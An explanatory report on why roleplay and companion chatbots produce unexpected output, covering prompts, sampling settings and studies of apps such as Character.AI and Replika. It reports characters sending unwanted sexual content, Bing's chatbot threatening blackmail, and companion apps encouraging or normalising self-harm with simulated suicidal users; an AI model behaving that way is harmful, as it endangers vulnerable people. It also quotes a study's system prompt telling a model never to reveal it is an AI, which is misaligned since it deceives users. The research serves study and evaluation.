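# Unpredictable output in roleplay language models when users steer them

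## What are roleplay models, and in what senses is their output unpredictable?

A roleplay model is a language model that speaks as a character or narrates a story with a user. Some companies train a model for roleplay, and others give a general model written instructions. AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the company Latitude, popularized the idea in December 2019. On Character.AI, Replika and Chai, people talk with an AI friend, partner or fictional figure, sometimes for months. Researchers tend to call these models "role-playing language agents", the term used in the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026).

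Roleplay models sometimes produce text that nobody asked for. In an invented example, a woman uses a companion app to talk with Matthias, a bad-tempered innkeeper whom another user wrote. When she types that she likes his coat, Matthias tells her that nobody has spoken kindly to him in eleven years and asks her to marry him.

### The parts of a roleplay system

A language model generated the second of the two short messages the woman sees. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. The service draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature raises or lowers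 the chance of drawing unlikely tokens.

A model that has only learned to continue general text will continue almost anything, including abuse. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, please raters and refuse harmful requests, a stage called post-training. This makes harmful content less likely, though Shanahan and colleagues warn that it can also make a model less creative. Post-training is a large part of a companion company's product. In August 2024, Character.AI announced that it would use other companies' models more and put more of its own resources into post-training (quoted in Willison, 2024).

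Before the woman typed anything, the service had placed a system prompt at the top of the text, containing instructions from the developer that users rarely see. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study that tests roleplay models with simulated users, prints the system prompt it used. That prompt requires the model to inhabit the character fully and never step out of it. The model must also put speech in quotation marks and narration between asterisks, describe only the character's own words and actions, and never disclose that it is an AI.

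The character description comes next. In it, Matthias's creator set down his traits, his past and his greeting. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters using a model the user chooses, has fields for a description, a first message and several alternative greetings. Even a very short description can strongly steer the model's output in one direction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, gives examples from 2026 such as "Violent to everyone but you." If Matthias's description calls him starved of affection, his proposal is less surprising to someone who has read it.

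The model's input also includes the conversation history. The service resends the earlier messages at every turn because the model has no other record of the scene unless the service supplies one. All of this input has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account when it writes the next reply. When the window is full, some of the input has to be left out.

In AI Dungeon, up to 70% of the context window goes to what Latitude's help pages call required elements: the player's instructions, notes on plot and style, a story summary and the player's last action. If these exceed the limit, the software keeps the last action whole and trims or drops the less important notes. About half of the remaining space goes to recent story, a quarter to background entries that certain words trigger, and a quarter to stored memories. Long instructions therefore leave less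 room for the recent events they are meant to govern. If the window holds 4,000 tokens and the required elements take their full share, 1,200 tokens remain, of which about 600, or roughly 450 English words, are recent story.

The last part is the filter, a separate check that blocks, replaces or interrupts text it classifies as breaking the rules. Matthias's abrupt, silly proposal would probably pass, because a filter for forbidden content doesn't block a reply merely for not suiting the scene.

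### Three kinds of service, and what the user controls

Interactive fiction gives the user the most control. The story is told in turns, and the narrator must continue from the actions the player types. An AI Dungeon player can write what their character does or says, or write the next piece of the story. Latitude trained an early version partly on adventure stories from the web, but players can add their own instructions. AI Dungeon's *New Player Guide* compares this to "programming the brain of an author", and the AI Dungeon guidebook lists what the instructions can affect, including the writing style, the level of conflict, events and how characters behave. According to AI Dungeon's *Reference Glossary*, players can also edit or undo any single entry, whether they or the model wrote it. If a player deletes a marriage proposal, the next reply continues from a history in which it never happened.

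A companion app centres on a lasting relationship with an AI character. The user chooses or writes that character, talks to it, and can often rate its replies or ask for another version (regeneration). Steering includes all of these actions and anything else a user does to direct the output. The choice of character matters more on some apps than on others. Replika users build up a relationship with a companion of their own, whereas Character.AI offers a large catalogue of ready-made characters. Some of these are named for their faults, such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully". *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested both apps. It avoided such characters because they could inflate the measured rate of harm, and ran its Character.AI tests on one boyfriend and one girlfriend character.

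General assistants such as ChatGPT can also play a character if the user asks in an ordinary message. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which work alongside a chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories. These settings carry over into new chats and shape the assistant's general manner. A character such as an innkeeper may exist only as a few lines in the conversation, whereas the company has trained a default manner into the assistant.

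These services overlap. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes "Narrator" characters that contain a whole cast and run scenes or role-playing games. Users who talk to one are playing interactive fiction inside a companion app.

### How much people use them

OpenRouter is a company that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens processed there by open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models handled roughly a third of all OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on them made up about a sixth of the total. Proprietary models also handled much of the roleplay traffic, though their share fell from around 70% in May 2025 to around 42% late in the year.

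This data covers one routing platform's traffic in 2025 and does not measure how many people roleplay. It leaves out models that people run on their own machines and companies' closed internal systems. Tokens are also an awkward unit because they include the input as well as the reply, so token totals count the same sentences repeatedly when a long roleplay resends its history at every turn.

The category labels are rougher than the percentage suggests. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that the labels begin only in May 2025 and are based on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. An automatic classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The "roleplay" label is also broad, with nearly 60% of its tokens falling under role-playing games and 15.4% under adult content. The authors, who work at OpenRouter and the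 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that open models attract this use because they have fewer content restrictions. That is plausible, but they could not check it because they had no access to the conversations. The figures are good evidence that roleplay was a major use of open-weight models on this platform, but weak evidence about anything beyond it.

### Does the model have a character of its own?

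Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue model plays characters and has no single fixed character underneath. The system prompt introduces a character, necessarily in few words, and the conversation then extends or overwrites it. A user can therefore lead the model into playing a quite different character without meaning to. The model's characters come from its training text, and since novels and screenplays are full of rejected lovers, a suitable conversation can bring one out. Shanahan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a startling reply reveals the model's real personality. People drew that sort of conclusion in February 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and claimed to be in love with another.

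They compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a script. Many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new word rules some of them out. Before Matthias answers, he could be a gruff man who grunts at compliments, a shy one who changes the subject, or a desperate one who proposes.

The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The model names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. The paper adds that the effect disappears if the system records its choice in a hidden note. This exception matters more now than it did in 2023,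 because many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a service that kept such notes from turn to turn could keep a character's secret consistent.

The 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues is a conceptual argument about base models, which have had no post-training. They say it is unclear how post-training affects their account. Commercial services generally use post-trained models, and there is some reason to think that these have a default manner to fall back on. *ArcANE* (2026), which tests whether models stay in character as a story moves on, describes a widely reported failure in which models gradually lose the persona and give generic replies, even though its description is still in the context. There should be no particular tendency toward generic replies in a model with no default manner. So the 2023 account explains how a conversation can produce a new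 character better than it explains why an existing one fades into the tone of an assistant.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who complain about unpredictable characters often conflate at least four different things. One is that the same input can produce different replies. When the woman presses the button for another version, Matthias, who had been about to marry, tells her to wipe her boots. The text before his reply is the same, but the model has sampled different tokens.

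Output can also change unpredictably over many turns. The character may gradually depart from its description (persona drift), or the scene may become steadily more sexual, violent or hostile (escalation). Each reply may seem consistent with the one before it, even when the hundredth message is clearly different from the fifth.

A reply can also fail to match what the user wanted. This depends on the user, so the same reply can suit one person but not another. For example, insults from "Alice the Bully" are not a malfunction if the user chose her for them. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* found that young people expected different things of different characters. It proposes studying AI characters by type because evaluations of whole platforms often give conflicting results.

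Finally, the service may change its model or its rules, so a character may change or become unavailable even if the user writes exactly as before. AI Dungeon moved its paying players from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3 in July 2020. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 on 25 November 2025, according to the *Character.AI* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and agreed to sell assets to Disney.

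Output can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose the woman regenerates the reply twenty times and Matthias proposes in nineteen of them. His answer barely varies, and his creator might have predicted it, but it is still not what she wanted. Lowering the temperature would not help her, since the most likely reply is the one she dislikes. An AI Dungeon player who opens the same door twenty times and finds twenty different rooms gets far more variation and may be delighted. If a character gradually turned romantic by about the fortieth message with nearly every user, the company could predict the change from its logs even though it surprised each user. A service that always picked the most probable token would give much the same reply to the same input every day until it replaced the model.

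Users do not always want less surprise. AI Dungeon players can submit an empty turn and let the model continue the story without direction, and SillyTavern's alternative greetings let a user try several openings before choosing one. Some young people on Character.AI seek out what *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* labels "Dark Soul" characters, who are morally complicated and suited to anguished stories. But users also want the output to make sense. *ArcANE* describes the attraction as the experience of a living character whose behaviour stays coherent and responsive as the story unfolds. Users could still disagree about Matthias. One who came for comedy might accept him immediately, while one who wanted a quiet talk might close the app, even though the innkeeper's message would be the same in both chat logs.

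## What do users and chat logs show about unwanted or escalating content?

Some Character.AI users have met a character much like Matthias. One complained on Reddit that a character had "immediately proposed" after a single compliment. The user wanted a character who would fall in love, but not so soon. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* quotes this post from a collection of 2,078 posts on seven Reddit forums, with the wording changed to protect its author.

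Posts like this one show that characters do such things. It is much harder to find out how often, because outside researchers generally cannot see the private conversations. They have instead read what creators write into their characters, collected complaints, interviewed users, recorded conversations on an app of their own, and sent simulated users to talk to commercial apps. These methods measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

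### What creators write into their characters

Between April and August 2025, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected 5,761,412 character descriptions by 337,863 creators on Character.AI and analysed 2,468 of them. One sample held 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters, chosen by likes and by messages exchanged. The other held 1,000 English-language characters picked at random. The median popular character had about 28.8 million exchanges with users, compared with 796 for the median random one.

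| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| An imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| An unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

A description can count in more than one row, and the categories are broad. "Intimate" covers husbands, girlfriends, secret crushes, and characters whose creators call them "charming" in a way that makes romance likely, so the 63% is not the share of sexual characters. "Violence or abuse" covers murderers, people who shout at the user, and devoted partners who would kill for them. The researchers say the language in these descriptions is not especially graphic.

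When a description includes violence, the character is more often violent towards the user than the other way round. Some creators present this as an obstacle in a love story, where a cruel man will change if the user finds the right approach. A reply in which such a character loses his temper follows his creator's instructions, but it may still surprise the user. Character.AI lets creators write up to 32,000 characters of backstory and behaviour and keep that text private, while the tagline that helps users find a character is limited to 50 characters.

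Violent descriptions were nearly twice as common among the popular characters as among the random ones. Users may like violent characters, or the site may show them to more people; the study did not try to separate these explanations. A larger limitation is that descriptions record what creators wanted, not what the model wrote. The study also leaves open whether a violent description always produces a violent character. These figures are good evidence that Character.AI has a large supply of intimate and sometimes dark material, but they don't show how often conversations take a turn that users dislike.

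### Romance and sex that users did not ask for

Some Reddit users were surprised or annoyed at how easily characters turned a conversation towards romance or sex. Some of them, like the user with the sudden fiancée, mostly objected to the pace. Others found it disturbing, especially when a character began to flirt in a family story or another scene they had meant to be wholesome. One user posted a screenshot of a character describing sexual coercion, with a warning that readers might find it as upsetting as they had. In a mild case from the researchers' own testing, one of them asked a character how old it was, and the exchange quickly took on intimate undertones.

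Users made the same complaint in interviews. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) spoke to 16 adults in Australia who used companion apps. One said the characters sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Another, who was new to the apps, hadn't known what to expect from his character and felt uncomfortable with what he got.

But some of the same interviewees had sought risky content. One man repeatedly started sexual conversations with a female character and said he had to be very careful not to take them further, because "the system can give you anything". A woman who wanted to vent talked to a harsh character, whose messages grew harsher and, in her word, "toxic". She said the exchange made her angrier and that she kept thinking about the character afterwards. Her exchange is hard to classify as wanted or unwanted, because the character first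 helped her vent, as she had intended, but the argument then turned into something she had not sought.

A study of sixteen people can show that these experiences exist and describe them in some detail, but not how common each one is. The researchers recruited through Facebook and Reddit and excluded anyone who had a serious mental-health condition or was in psychiatric treatment at the time. The exclusion was sensible, but it removed some of the people whom an unpleasant turn in a conversation might affect most.

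Some unwanted content comes from outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, which they chose as the most widely used apps that focus on simulated relationships and let users heavily customise characters. In November 2025, a researcher followed a fixed script to sign up for each app, create or choose a character, try the features, pay for a subscription and cancel it. Other team members then reviewed the recordings and noted every instance of certain features, including erotic or objectifying content.

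The researchers noted 32 such instances, 24 of them in Linky. Paradot had four, HiWaifu and Nomi two each, and Replika none. Most of the material in Linky consisted of sexualised pictures and scenarios involving women. The app also sent many unsolicited messages, some of them sexually explicit, and promoted them through notifications and the chat list. The team could not always tell whether a person or a model had written them. Erotic content began to appear before the researcher had chosen which gender to talk to, so a user can receive it without having done any steering beyond installing the app.

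Replika may still make sexual advances despite its zero in this study. Rauh and colleagues studied the apps' design, and their researcher sent each character only a few messages. They say that this is not a systematic test of the underlying models, and that short sessions cannot reveal behaviour that takes longer to emerge. Their account presented the user as a man looking for a female character, so another profile might have received different material.

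They noticed that characters on all five apps talked of a bond with the user very soon after the first messages, and were often vulnerable or pining from the start. This helps to explain the hasty proposals. A company that sells companionship has a reason to make the bond form quickly, but a user who only wanted to chat may find it odd.

The team also searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps, written between April 2025 and April 2026, for complaints that matched what they had seen. For each type of behaviour on each app, a program picked out the 20 reviews closest in wording to a short definition of the behaviour, and the researchers counted how many actually described it. This is a reasonable way to check that ordinary users notice the same things, but it can't show how many do, because the researchers read only 20 reviews for each behaviour on each app.

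Users have posted companion chats on Reddit as well as complaints, and *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), by Renwen Zhang and colleagues, classifies the harmful behaviour in those chats. Rauh and colleagues cite the study, and *Caught in a Mafia Romance* cites it for unwanted sexual interactions. A posted conversation is better evidence than a recollection because readers can see the character's words. However, the person who posted it chose where it begins and ends, so the message that led to the harmful behaviour may be missing.

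### Complaints that characters hold back too much

On the Character.AI forums, users complained far more often about getting too little sexual or romantic behaviour than about getting too much. They said the company's restrictions had made characters dull as well as chaste. One user said a favourite character, once adventurous, had become passive and forgetful. Others were annoyed by filters that cut replies off halfway.

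*Caught in a Mafia Romance* gives no count for either complaint. The researchers read the posts to learn the range of users' experiences and say they were not trying to measure how common each one was, so "far more common" is their impression from extensive reading. That impression is probably fair for the forums but is weaker evidence about Character.AI's users as a whole. Users who came for romance and had it interrupted have an ongoing reason to complain to fellow enthusiasts, while those upset by an advance may delete the app. The researchers also gathered 830 posts specifically about feeling "addicted" to the app, so they did not intend the collection to reflect the usual mix of topics.

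Both complaints can be true of the same model, which can produce flirtation for someone who wanted a family drama and avoid it with someone who wanted a love scene. If the company made all its characters tamer or bolder, it would help one group at the expense of the other. The researchers suggest letting users hide characters that are clearly meant for intimacy, or adding content tags like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. These measures would help people avoid characters designed for romance, but would do less for those who chose a character with no romance in its description and got some anyway.

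### Whom users blame

Users on the Character.AI forums disagreed about whether the company or the character's creator was to blame for a bad reply. One user blamed a poor experience on a creator who did not know how to use the site correctly. Some creators seem to accept responsibility, and they take a misbehaving character offline to rework it or warn users in its greeting that it may act unexpectedly. Others think their responsibility ends with the warning, because they can't fully control what the character says. Some creators had put a lot of work into a character that still derailed the roleplay.

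Another group of users blamed the person chatting with the character. When one user reported an aggressive character, another asked what that person had done to make it act that way. People who hold this view often apply it to themselves. They correct a character when it gets a name wrong, and one said they were teaching the model that real relationships are not always happy.

Many users and creators also believed that characters learn from other people's conversations, so a stranger's habits could explain an odd reply. One user wanted to know who was teaching the characters a particular fetish. Another suspected that the model had learned from fan fiction in which consent is doubtful. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports these theories without testing them, so they are evidence only of what users think.

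The disagreement is understandable because the user may not be able to read the character's full description, the creator can't see the conversation, and neither can inspect the model or the company's own instructions. The paper also mentions earlier research in which Replika users tended to blame the developers when their romance with the companion ran into trouble. One likely reason is that no other user had written the character.

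### What people wrote in 17,305 recorded exchanges

Because users' conversations are private, Deng and colleagues built their own app. They took the 500 most popular Character.AI characters from an outside directory, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write backstories and typical scenes for them and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate the replies. They recruited 102 adults in Australia who already used companion apps. For a week, each participant talked to characters for about ten minutes a day and reported their mood by choosing an emoji. Participants then spent a week without the app.

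The participants produced 17,305 exchanges, each with one message and one reply. OpenAI's moderation tool screened all of them, and two of the researchers checked those it flagged. The researchers also used questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety to sort the participants into four research groups, whose labels are not diagnoses. The "comorbid risk" group scored high on all three.

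| Group (people) | Exchanges | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm | Sexual | Hate | Any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (57) | 9,211 | 1,249 | 921 | 36 | 17 | 3 | 24.2% |
| Anxiety-dominant (12) | 2,421 | 105 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.0% |
| Mild distress (10) | 1,661 | 84 | 92 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11.2% |
| Comorbid risk (23) | 4,012 | 220 | 101 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 8.8% |
| All (102) | 17,305 | 1,658 | 1,153 | 70 | 23 | 8 | 16.8% |

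About one exchange in six was flagged, almost 97% of them for violence and harassment. The healthy group had by far the highest share of flagged exchanges, even though they averaged about 162 exchanges each, fewer than any other group. This is likely because many of them enjoyed violent stories. But the paper gives only group totals, so a few people who roleplayed fights all week could account for much of the difference.

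The 16.8% is not a rate of harm, or even of unpleasantness. One of the paper's harassment examples is a conversation with Miles Morales, a Spider-Man character, about "fat cats" who get comfortable at other people's expense. In a self-harm example, a participant asks Walter White from *Breaking Bad* whether he would rather die or go to prison, and he chooses death, which is entirely in character. Deng and colleagues worry that the app cannot reliably tell such fiction from a real person's thinking, and for some users this is a serious concern.

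The flags also don't show whether the offending words came from the user, the character or both, because each flag applies to a message and its reply together. In the published example of violence, the participant describes a gory attack and the character, a villain from a Japanese comic, cheers him on. In the example of hate, the participant makes a hostile remark about an ethnic group and the character answers blandly. The user went first both times, but the researchers picked these examples to illustrate categories, and a handful of examples can't establish who usually goes first in nearly 3,000 flagged exchanges. Finding out would require scoring each message separately and reading the turns before it. Even then, it would be unclear who wanted the result, since a player may start a fight in a tavern without wanting a detailed description of the injuries.

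### Why so few of the exchanges were sexual

Only 23 exchanges, or about one in 750, were sexual. This is surprisingly few, since the characters came from a site where creators designed more than half of the popular ones for intimacy. The most likely reason is the model, GPT-4.1. Deng and colleagues report that its characters clearly refused explicit sexual requests, usually by joking or changing the subject while staying in role, but rarely refused violence. With a less strictly trained model, some of the sexual requests would probably have led to long sexual scenes and many more flags.

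This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a refused request still counts as a flagged exchange, as the paper's own example shows. If participants had kept asking despite refusals, the count would be higher than 23, so they must have asked rarely or given up soon after the first refusal. They knew that a university was storing their conversations, and a mood survey appeared after every five minutes of chat. Both may have discouraged romantic requests.

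The category is also narrow. It covers content meant to arouse, so it shouldn't include ordinary flirting or a character's marriage proposal. The low figure therefore doesn't show that unwanted romance is rare on companion apps, or even that it was rare on this one. Of the 102 participants, 93 rated the characters at least as good as they expected from earlier experience. That suggests the app was of reasonable quality, but not that its conversations were typical of Character.AI. Running the same characters on two or three different models would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

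### Did the conversations become more extreme?

The recorded exchanges are dated and in order, so they can be used to check for escalation, which a single complaint usually can't. Over the week, the share of exchanges flagged for harassment fell from about 8.0% on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and the share flagged for violence fell from about 11.6% to 8.8%. Sexual content, hate and self-harm stayed below 0.5% every day, without a clear trend.

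Participants may have tried their wildest ideas first and then moved to milder ones. Flag counts also don't measure how severe each exchange was, so a story could grow more brutal while fewer of its exchanges were flagged. Still, the counts show no sign of people drifting towards constant violence within a week.

Deng and colleagues found a build-up within each day. On average, the first flag came 13% to 46% of the way through a day's conversation, depending on the group and the day, and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. They conclude that risky content tends to emerge after the user and character have established some relationship.

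The reported positions could arise without any build-up, because a few flags placed at random would produce roughly the same averages. If n flags fall at random in a conversation, the first comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through and the last n/(n + 1). With two flags, the averages are one third and two thirds, and with four they are one fifth and four fifths. A better test would compare the share of flagged exchanges early and late in each conversation, or measure how severe those exchanges were.

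The paper also argues that risky content followed a less stable pattern among vulnerable users. In the healthy group, the stretch between the first and last flag usually covered 40% to 50% of the day's conversation. In the anxiety-dominant group, it ranged from over 60% on the first day to 5% on the last. But that group had 12 people and about 21 flags a day (146 over the week), so one person chatting less on a given day could change the average considerably. The instability may be real, but showing it would require a larger group.

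The paper suggests from these patterns that the healthy users were probably testing boundaries on purpose, while the vulnerable users more often had their boundaries crossed. The timing of flags can't establish this, because an irregular pattern doesn't show whether anybody minded the content.

### What companion apps do when the user is in crisis

Companion characters can also produce dangerous content when a user is in distress. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They had a language model play six invented users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, whose risk factors and warning signs came from clinical research on suicide. Each user talked to every companion app tested in two situations, one in which they had suicidal thoughts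 without a plan and one in which they were planning suicide.

The researchers tested Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader) and four general assistants. They kept ten conversations of 20 turns for each combination, 960 in all. They then used another model, GPT-5.4, to check every reply for nine harmful and seven protective behaviours.

In 170 (71%) of the 240 companion-app conversations at the planning stage, the character glorified or normalised self-harm, encouraged the user towards it, or gave harmful information. The paper calls these escalation behaviours, and the judge found all three in about a third of the 170 conversations.

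In this test, harmful behaviour was about as common with the best friend and the therapist as with the bullying cheerleader, so an unpleasant choice of character does not explain the result. Five or more harmful behaviours appeared in 85.0% of the friend's conversations, 92.5% of the therapist's and 86.7% of the cheerleader's. These small differences mean little because there was only one character of each type.

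The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general assistants 5.0, but the assistants varied widely. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, the same as the companion app Replika, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. By the judge's assessment, Grok recognised the user's risk in 85.0% of its conversations, yet it still had five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5% of them.

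Replika's average rose from 6.0 at the earlier stage to 18.0 at the planning stage, and the best friend's rose from 10.6 to 21.2, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. These figures compare separate conversations in which the user started at different stages, so they do not show a character becoming worse from one turn to the next. Liao and colleagues add that the judge may react more strongly to explicit content, and that the simulated user may behave differently once it has a plan.

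There are also reasons to be careful with the judging, which was done by a single model. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful and protective behaviours and mostly agreed with them, but their review did not cover the judge's verdicts on the conversations. In the companion apps, the behaviour that increased most at the planning stage was taking the place of professional care, and only four of the six experts accepted its definition. The paper acknowledges that a single judge model may favour its own maker's products, and OpenAI makes both the judge and one of the two best performers. The gap between the best and worst systems is so large that this bias probably does not explain all of it.

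The 71% figure comes from scripted users whose situations the researchers made as serious as possible, so it doesn't estimate how often real people in crisis get such replies, let alone how often they occur in companion conversations generally. It does show that apps open to the public in mid-2026 could fail this way repeatedly without anyone trying to trick them. Transcripts that families have filed in lawsuits suggest that real users face this danger too.

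### Why nobody can give a rate per conversation

Estimating what share of conversations contain unwanted content requires a representative sample of real conversations and a way to know what each user wanted, and no study here has both.

Users choose whether to complain, and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations there are for each complaint. Users have so many exchanges with these characters that even a very rare fault would produce plenty of complaints. If one exchange in a million went badly wrong, a character with 28.8 million exchanges would have produced about 29 bad ones. The Reddit posts are equally consistent with that rate and with one a thousand times higher.

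When researchers script the users, they know exactly how many conversations took place, but they also decide what those conversations are about. Liao and colleagues chose crises, and Rauh and colleagues chose the first steps of a new user. Neither study shows what happens to someone who has talked to the same character every evening for a year.

The companies that run roleplay apps hold the real conversations, and Character.AI offers researchers no official way to collect them. Deng and colleagues built their own app because access and ethics ruled out recording conversations there. Their 17,305 exchanges are the closest to a proper sample in these studies, but the participants were volunteers using an unfamiliar app, and the researchers didn't ask them which replies they had wanted.

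Even with full access to chat logs, it would be hard to tell which content users didn't want. A log of a conversation with "Alice the Bully" contains plenty of insults, but the user presumably wanted most of them. Deleting or regenerating a reply suggests that the user disliked it, but people also regenerate replies they like, to see what else the character might have said.

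## How much of the surprise is chance in choosing words?

The model picks each token by a random draw, so Matthias can grunt in one version of a reply and propose in the next. The same draw happens in replies that nobody regenerates, so chance plays some part in any roleplay. How much depends on the model's probabilities and a few settings.

### From scores to words

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

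pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the favourite wins more often, and a high temperature narrows them.

Suppose Matthias can respond to the compliment by grunting, which has a score of 2, changing the subject, which has a score of 1, or proposing, which has a score of −1. A real model scores tens of thousands of tokens and needs many of them to write a reply, but the arithmetic is the same if we treat each response as a single choice.

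| Temperature | Grunts | Changes the subject | Proposes | At least one proposal in 50 independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 79.8% | 19.1% | 1.1% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 60.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% | 99% |

The last column is the chance of at least one proposal in 50 replies, 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰, where p is the probability of a proposal in any one reply. Even at the lowest of these temperatures, a response whose probability seems negligible in a single reply has a good chance of appearing over an evening.

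The last column is correct for fifty regenerations of the same reply, but not for fifty replies in a row, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Once the input includes a proposal from Matthias, a second is probably more likely than the first was. Forty replies in which he only grunts probably make a proposal less likely. The user also affects the odds by answering and by choosing which regenerated reply to keep. Over a real conversation, the chance of a proposal could therefore be well above or below 83%.

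### Cut-offs and repetition penalties

A model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so the very unlikely ones can together have a sizeable probability, and a single absurd word can spoil a sentence. Most services therefore remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

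The choice between top-p and min-p can matter a great deal to Matthias. At a temperature of 1.5, a top-p of 0.9 rules out a proposal because the other two responses already add up to 91.8%. A min-p of 0.1 allows it because its probability of 8.2% is more than a tenth of the most likely response's 60.7%, and at least one proposal is then nearly certain in fifty regenerations.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and illustrated it with two unfinished sentences. One comes from a fantasy scene and breaks off after "The battle that ensued". The model gives "was" a 70.3% probability of coming next at a temperature of 1, but only 11.9% at a temperature of 3, where many other words are nearly as likely. The other sentence breaks off just before saying what is dispersed to make a rainbow. The same rise in temperature lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3%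 to 34.4%, and words like "moisture" become real possibilities. At the higher temperature, min-p still allows a range of continuations for the battle but only "light" and "sunlight" for the rainbow. The paper suggests that fantasy roleplay needs both behaviours, since a new character could have any of a hundred names but should keep the one he is given.

Roleplay users also adjust repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty can unintentionally make other outputs more likely. If Matthias has grunted a lot and a penalty lowers the score for grunting by 1.5, the probability of a proposal at temperature 1.0 more than doubles, from 3.5% to 7.8%, although the proposal's score hasn't changed.

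The penalties also act on words, not ideas, so a character who can no longer "smirk" may start to "grin" in every message. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that looping begins earlier, when the model's internal state becomes confined to a small region, and that rules that only adjust probabilities cannot reliably stop it.

### Does min-p improve creative text?

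Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more varied text, especially at high temperatures. In their human study, participants scored samples for quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, and the paper reported that min-p consistently beat top-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the scores and disagreed. The original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling with no cut-off. In the high-diversity setting, min-p was significantly better in five of twelve comparisons, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study that used a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. Min-p led at some high temperatures, but every method scored worse at those temperatures than at lower ones.

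The critics are right that the evidence doesn't support the word "consistently". Min-p may still have a small advantage, because all twelve differences in the reanalysis favoured it, and a strict correction can hide a modest effect in a study of about fifty people. But the same people made all the ratings, so the twelve results are not independent.

Min-p does seem to keep text readable at very high temperatures. On a set of hard science questions with four options each, a small model at a temperature of 3 scored 0.9% with no cut-off, presumably because it rarely wrote a usable answer. With min-p it scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing. This is a good reason to use min-p for roleplay at a very high temperature, but there is little evidence either way at ordinary temperatures. Neither paper tested a long roleplay.

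### Post-training narrows the range

These settings can only redistribute the probabilities that the model supplies, and post-training often makes those more lopsided. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence by comparing a model trained to imitate example summaries with one trained further on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning.

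There were two exceptions. A third measure, which counts how often the outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference between the models. The models also showed no clear difference when they followed general instructions, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were fairly close to evenly spread. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base model also slightly favoured 7, so post-training probably exaggerated an existing bias. Adjusting the temperature did not remove this bias.

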